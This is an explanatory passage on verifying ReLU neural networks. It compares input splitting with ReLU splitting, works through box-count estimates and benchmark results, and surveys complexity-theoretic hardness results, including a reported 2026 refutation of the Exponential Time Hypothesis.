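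Two simple entries help separate the effect of splitting from the effect of tight bounds. Agate, which combines input splitting with the loose bounds of plain IBP, proved 85 of the 139 provable ACAS Xu properties. SuperSimple computes tight symbolic bounds but doesn't split, and it proved 54. The comparison is imperfect because Agate ran on a graphics processor and SuperSimple did not. Agate was also slow, proving only 3 of the first 45 cases on the list and taking 38 to 97 seconds for each, while PyRAT proved all 45 in less than 3 seconds each.

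Ladner and colleagues also report results for other networks with few inputs. The table shows how many properties four of the tools each proved. A dash means the competition's results have no entry for the tool.

| Benchmark | Inputs | α,β-CROWN | PyRAT | Agate | SuperSimple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 139 | 139 | 85 | 54 |
| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 4 | 59 | 59 | 0 | 14 |
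| TLL Verify Bench (synthetic networks) | 2 | 20 | 20 | 6 | – |
| LSNC-ReLU (stability of a controller) | 6 | 68 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Cersyve (safety of controllers) | 2 to 6 | 6 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

IBP with splitting can be impractical even for a network with only two inputs, because the boxes have to shrink to about m/L, and L can be enormous if the network is deep. Agate's zeros may also have other causes, since its developer describes it as an early implementation that lacks some features. The results don't show whether the leading tools split the input or the ReLU units in each case.

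Properties with almost no margin also cause disputes between verifiers. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the required constraints within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and the judges could in principle count both answers as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample must lie exactly within the permitted inputs. If its output violates the property only when the judges allow an error of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the judges don't use the counterexample to penalise a tool that proved the property.

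## When does input splitting become too expensive?

Input splitting takes too much computation when more than a handful of inputs strongly affect the output, because each extra input multiplies the number of boxes. An image classifier has hundreds of inputs, so verifiers for such networks usually split the ReLU units instead.

### The number of boxes

A verifier never has to cut a box of width m/L or less, where m is the margin and L is the Lipschitz constant of the interval extension. If every side of the input box has width w, we can cut each side into about L · w/m parts of this width. With d inputs, that makes about

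(L · w/m)^d

boxes. The table assumes that L · w/m is 100 and that a computer bounds a million boxes per second.

| Inputs | Boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 0.01 seconds |
| 4 | 10^8 | 100 seconds |
| 5 | 10^10 | 2.8 hours |
| 6 | 10^12 | 12 days |
| 8 | 10^16 | 317 years |
| 784 (an image of 28 × 28 pixels) | 10^1568 | about 10^1554 years |

With five inputs, halving the margin or doubling L multiplies the number of boxes needed by 32. In a deep network, the wrapping effect can make L very large.

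For the image, even one cut per pixel would make 2^784, or about 10^236, boxes. Cutting only some of the pixels makes fewer boxes, but each cut narrows the bound only slightly. Suppose all 784 pixels contribute equally to the bound's width, and each contribution is proportional to the width of that pixel's interval. Halving one pixel's interval then narrows the bound by 1/1,568 of its original width. Narrowing it by 10% takes 157 such cuts for every final box, which makes 2^157, or about 2 × 10^47, boxes.

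### Why verifiers usually need far fewer

The worst-case count assumes that every part of the input box is as close to the limit as the worst point. In fact, a verifier can stop cutting earlier wherever the output is further below the limit. Take one input, and suppose the output falls with slope s on both sides of its maximum, which lies in the middle of the input interval. At distance r from the maximum, the local margin is m + s · r, so boxes of width (m + s · r)/L are narrow enough there. That makes about L/(m + s · r) boxes per unit of length, and adding these up over the whole interval gives about

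(2L/s) · ln(1 + s · w/(2m))

boxes. If L · w/m is 100 and s is L/2, this is about 13 boxes instead of 100. Halving the margin adds about three boxes, whereas it would double the worst-case count.

The verifier also needs fewer boxes when some inputs have little effect on the bound's width. Suppose the bound on a box with sides h₁ to h₅ is at most L₁h₁ + … + L₅h₅ wide, where L₁ to L₅ add up to L. If the last three inputs contribute at most m/2 in total without any cuts, the verifier only has to cut the first two until they together contribute at most m/2. This takes at most 200 parts each, or 40,000 boxes instead of 10^10.

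Tighter bounds help by lowering L, and they can make splitting a box unnecessary, as symbolic bounds did in the steering example from the previous section.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, tested a verifier called BaBSB on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs. BaBSB splits the input and bounds each box with linear programs. It settled 185 of 188 properties within an hour each on one processor core. On a sample of 20 properties it averaged 1.81 seconds per box, and at that rate an hour allows only about 2,000 boxes.

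Much of this came from choosing the right side to cut. Before each cut, BaBSB quickly estimates how much cutting each side would improve the bound and picks the one with the highest estimate. A version that always cut the longest side needed about ten times as many boxes.

### Clusters of boxes around the worst point

Uneven cutting saves less if the output is nearly flat around its worst point, because many boxes there have almost the same small margin. Kearfott and Du, in *The Cluster Problem in Global Optimization*, analysed this for programs that minimise a function of one variable. Such a program discards every box whose lower bound is above the lowest value found so far. Many small boxes near the minimum can survive this test however often the program cuts them. A verifier has the same difficulty if the worst output is equal to the limit or very close to it.

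Suppose all the remaining boxes have width ε, and the lower bound on each is too low by at most K · ε^α, where α is the order of convergence. The n-th box from the minimum starts at distance nε, and the program discards it if the function there is more than K · ε^α above its minimum.

- **Smooth minimum:** if the second derivative is at least μ, the function has risen by at least μ(nε)²/2. The program therefore discards every box with n > √(2K/μ) · ε^((α−2)/2). For first-order bounds this threshold grows like 1/√ε as the boxes shrink. For second-order bounds it is √(2K/μ), whatever the width.
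- **Pointed minimum:** if the function rises with slope at least s on both sides, it has risen by at least s · nε. With first-order bounds, the program discards every box with n > K/s, which doesn't depend on ε.

Kearfott and Du tested this on (x − 1)², whose minimum is at 1, written as x(x − 2) + 1, which has first-order bounds. The lower bound on the n-th box is n(n + 1)ε² − ε, so the box remains while n(n + 1) is at most 1/ε, which leaves about 1/√ε boxes on each side. The mean value form has second-order bounds. For the last column of the table, they started from [1.01, 5]. The minimum is then at the left end, where the slope is 0.02, so the function behaves like one side of a pointed minimum.

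| Box width at most | Boxes left: first-order, smooth minimum | Second-order, smooth minimum | First-order, minimum at a sloping end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 22 | 6 | 10 |
| 10⁻³ | 64 | 6 | 24 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 256 | 6 | 45 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 724 | 6 | 50 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2,048 | 6 | 51 |
| 10⁻⁷ | 8,192 | 6 | 51 |

In the last column, the lower bounds are too low by about ε, so K is about 1 and the predicted number of boxes is 1/0.02 = 50. A second-order formula, which also uses the second derivative, left only two boxes around the smooth minimum.

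For d inputs, the number of surviving boxes is roughly the one-input number raised to the power d, so with first-order bounds and a smooth minimum it grows like (1/ε)^(d/2). *Quasi Branch and Bound for Smooth Global Optimization* (2020) compares the total work needed to find the minimum to within a given error. The work grows like a power of 1/error with first-order bounds, but only in proportion to log(1/error) with second-order bounds, because a constant number of boxes remain after each halving.

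Optimisation researchers therefore usually ask for second-order bounds. The survey *Domain reduction techniques for global NLP and MINLP optimization* (2017) concludes that avoiding clusters requires at least second-order convergence, and *Convex Relaxations for Global Optimization Under Uncertainty Described by Continuous Random Variables* (2017) calls it critical for efficiency. This is right for smooth minima, but by the same calculation a flatter minimum, such as that of x⁴, needs fourth-order bounds, and a pointed one needs only first-order bounds. The survey also covers a different remedy, which is to prove that a small region around a solution contains no other solution, so the program can drop the whole region at once.

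ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their worst points are often sharp peaks, and first-order bounds then suffice even with many inputs. Suppose the output falls by at least s · r at distance r from its maximum, where r is the largest change in any input. The bound on a box of width h is at most L · h wide, so the verifier can discard the box if it contains any point with r ≥ L · h/s. The remaining boxes all lie in a cube of side 2L · h/s, so there are at most (2L/s)^d of them, regardless of h.

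For five inputs, L · w/m = 100 and s = L/2, at most 4⁵ = 1,024 boxes of each width survive. Each surviving box splits into 32 smaller ones, and after seven halvings of every side the boxes are narrow enough to discard. The verifier therefore examines at most about 230,000 boxes instead of 10^10. The count is still exponential in d, but its base now depends mainly on how loose the bounds are compared with the true slope, and the margin affects only the number of halvings.

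A ReLU network can also take its worst value along a whole edge of the input region, and then first-order bounds can leave a cluster of unproved boxes that grows as the boxes shrink. The network x + ReLU(y − x) from the previous section returns the larger of x and y, so it equals 1 along the top edge of the unit square. To prove that it never exceeds 1, suppose we cut the square into N × N boxes. IBP gives all N boxes in the top row the upper bound 1 + 1/N, so it proves none of them. Symbolic bounds are exact on all of them except the top-right corner box, so only that box remains unproved.

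### Splitting the ReLU units

*ReLU splitting* divides the problem into two cases, one where a chosen ReLU unit is active and one where it is inactive. The unit is linear in each case, so its kink disappears.

We can compare this with input splitting on a small network from Bunel and colleagues. Its inputs x₁ and x₂ lie in [−2, 2], two ReLU units receive x₁ + x₂ and −x₁ − x₂, and the network returns minus the sum of the units' outputs. We want to prove that the output is always above −5. The output equals −|x₁ + x₂|, so its minimum is −4, but IBP gives the bounds [−8, 0].

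1. If the first unit is active, x₁ + x₂ is at least 0, so the second unit is inactive. The output is −(x₁ + x₂), which is at least −4.
2. If the first unit is inactive, x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so the second unit returns −x₁ − x₂. The output is x₁ + x₂, which is again at least −4.

One split proves the property, but input splitting with IBP needs four boxes because cutting only one input still leaves a lower bound of −6.

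The difference grows with the number of inputs. Let the units receive plus and minus the sum of d inputs, and let the limit be −(2d + 1). ReLU splitting still needs two cases. IBP can't prove the property on any box until the verifier has cut every input once, so input splitting needs 2^d boxes, which is 1,024 for ten inputs. (Symbolic bounds prove this particular property without any splitting.)

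Once every unit is fixed as active or inactive, the network is a single affine function on a region with flat sides, and a linear program finds its exact maximum there. A network has finitely many units, so with exact arithmetic ReLU splitting always finishes, even if the margin is zero, when input splitting may run forever.

A network with N ReLU units has up to 2^N combinations of active and inactive units, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, so trying them all is infeasible for a large network. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, so the upper limit is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, though the actual number is smaller.

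First, many combinations never occur. The kinks of n units in the first layer are n flat surfaces in the input space, and with d inputs they cut it into at most

1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, d) is the number of ways to choose d of the n units. For 50 units, that is 1,276 regions with two inputs and about 2.4 million with five, compared with 2^50, or about 10^15, combinations. Each further layer of 50 units can cut every region into at most 2.4 million parts, so an ACAS Xu network has at most about 2 × 10^38 linear pieces.

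Second, the verifier stops early on most branches. It bounds each case while still approximating the remaining undecided units, and discards the case if the bound proves the property. Units that are always active or always inactive on the input box need no split.

The number of remaining cases depends heavily on which unit the verifier splits first. Neurify, the same group's successor to ReluVal, scores each undecided unit by the gradient of the output and bounds each case with a linear program. Bunel and colleagues' verifier BaBSR estimates how much fixing each unit would improve the output bound. It scores all the units in one backward pass, so choosing a unit takes little compute. *Learning to Split* uses reinforcement learning to guide the choice of unit.

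### Comparing the two kinds of splitting

With few inputs, the two kinds of splitting perform similarly if everything else is the same. On the ACAS Xu networks, Bunel and colleagues found little difference between a verifier that cuts the longest side of the input and one that splits the first undecided ReLU, with both using linear programs to compute bounds. BaBSB, which chooses its input cuts better, settled 98.40% of the properties in an hour. Reluplex, which splits ReLUs, settled 79.26% in two hours, though it used a slower program for its linear constraints.

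Tight bounds mattered more than the kind of split in this test. Planet, another verifier that splits ReLU units, computes its bounds on the hidden units once and reuses them. Bunel and colleagues' version recomputed them for every case. This took 1.69 seconds per case instead of 0.0015, but the version settled significantly more properties.

With many inputs, a good choice of ReLU unit wins. Bunel and colleagues also tested networks that classify 784-pixel images of digits, where the property was that no small change to any pixel alters the label. As a reference they used a general optimisation solver that represents each ReLU's two states by a variable equal to 0 or 1. On the easier properties for a network with 1,226 ReLU units, each verifier had 100 seconds per property:

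- BaBSR did better than the reference solver.
- BaBSB, which splits the input, settled some of the properties but far fewer than the reference solver.
- Reluplex, Planet, Neurify and the version with recomputed bounds, which all split ReLU units, settled none.

ReLU splitting alone therefore does not guarantee success on images. The version with recomputed bounds spent too long on each case, although the same approach had worked well on ACAS Xu. BaBSR uses looser bounds, but it examines many more cases and chooses them better. The reference solver was slightly ahead of BaBSR on the hardest properties for this network, but BaBSR was ahead throughout on a larger network with 4,804 ReLU units.

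Input splitting can perform poorly even when there are few inputs. Bunel and colleagues also built 81 synthetic networks with 5 to 25 inputs, in which the units of each layer were strongly correlated. The two verifiers that split the input performed worst on these, and the reference solver performed best. BaBSR also did poorly, because its score assumes that fixing one unit leaves the others unchanged, which is badly wrong when the units are correlated.

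Later work on images focused on ReLU splitting. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) considers only ReLU splits, on the grounds that input splitting is inefficient with many inputs.

### How hard verification is in the worst case

No known method avoids exponential growth on every network, and there is good reason to think none exists. Katz and colleagues, who built Reluplex, proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. If an algorithm could do it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows at most like a fixed power of the problem's size, then every problem whose solutions are easy to check could also be solved in polynomial time. This is impossible if P ≠ NP, a standard assumption that nobody has proved.

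Their proof needs networks with many layers. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves that the problem is already hard for a network with one hidden layer and one output. Finding a counterexample is NP-hard and proving that there is none is coNP-hard, but a fast algorithm for either would imply P = NP.

In these results, the number of inputs can grow with the network, so they don't rule out fast algorithms for networks with few inputs. When the number of layers is fixed, we can ask whether an algorithm could run in time g(d) · N^c, where d is the number of inputs, N is the size of the network's description, g is any function, and c is a constant that doesn't depend on d. Its running time would then grow with N at the same polynomial rate for five inputs as for two.

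*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that no such algorithm exists, even for one hidden layer, unless FPT = W[1]. FPT is the class of problems that have such algorithms. W[1] contains FPT, and researchers widely believe that some problems in W[1] have no such algorithm.

The proof turns a question about graphs into a verification problem. Suppose each vertex of a graph has one of k colours, and we want to know whether some k vertices, one of each colour, are all joined to each other. Froese and colleagues build a network with one hidden layer and k inputs, one for each colour. They give each vertex a number so that no two pairs of vertices have the same sum, as with 1, 2, 4 and 8. The sum of two inputs then identifies a pair of vertices, so ReLU units can detect whether an edge joins them.

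The network's largest output is k + k(k − 1)/2 if such a set of vertices exists, and at least 1 lower if it doesn't. For three colours, the largest output is either 6 or at most 5. A verifier that could quickly decide whether the output ever exceeds 5.5 would therefore answer the question about the graph.

Depth is a separate source of difficulty. Froese and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even with a single input if the number of layers is unlimited. This is consistent with the box count of L · w/m for one input, because L can grow exponentially with depth. For example, the two-unit layer 2 · ReLU(x) − 4 · ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of [0, 1] and falls back to 0 on the second half. Applying it 20 times makes a network with 1,048,576 linear pieces, and IBP's constant for that network is 6^20, or about 4 × 10^15.

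Froese and colleagues also bound the time needed to list the linear pieces and solve a linear program on each. With ℓ layers, counting the output layer, and at most n units per layer, this takes about n^((ℓ−1)d) steps, times a fixed power of N. Assuming the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* (ETH), they prove that for a fixed number of layers, any algorithm's exponent must grow in proportion to d.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula of a certain simple form has a solution. ETH states that, for some fixed c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs time 2^(cn) in the worst case. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026 with an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, roughly like n · log log n/√(log n). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives an independent refutation, and both come with proofs in the proof checker Lean.

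| Result | Assumption | Effect of the refutation |
|---|---|---|
| No fast algorithm for verifying networks with one hidden layer | P ≠ NP | None |
| No fast algorithm for one input and unlimited depth | P ≠ NP | None |
| No algorithm with running time g(d) · N^c for one hidden layer | FPT ≠ W[1] | Still open, but ETH was one reason to believe it |
| Listing the linear pieces is essentially optimal | ETH | The result has lost its support |

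If ETH is false, the hardness proofs remain valid, since they only show that a fast verifier would also solve some other problem quickly. FPT ≠ W[1] and P ≠ NP could also still be true. ETH implies FPT ≠ W[1], which implies P ≠ NP, but neither is known to imply ETH.

Listing the pieces may also still be essentially optimal. In *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, Lance Fortnow points out that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false. One of the consequences he lists is the lower bound for finding k mutually joined vertices in a graph, and the verification result depends on a version of that bound.

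The refutation doesn't make verifiers faster either. Fortnow notes that the new algorithm gives nothing new for problems such as the travelling salesman, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables. Szeider writes in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the algorithm is no better than exhaustive search on any formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

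The networks in these hardness proofs are specially constructed, and trained networks can be much easier to verify, as the results on ACAS Xu show. But according to *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026), small random changes to the weights do not make exact verification easy.
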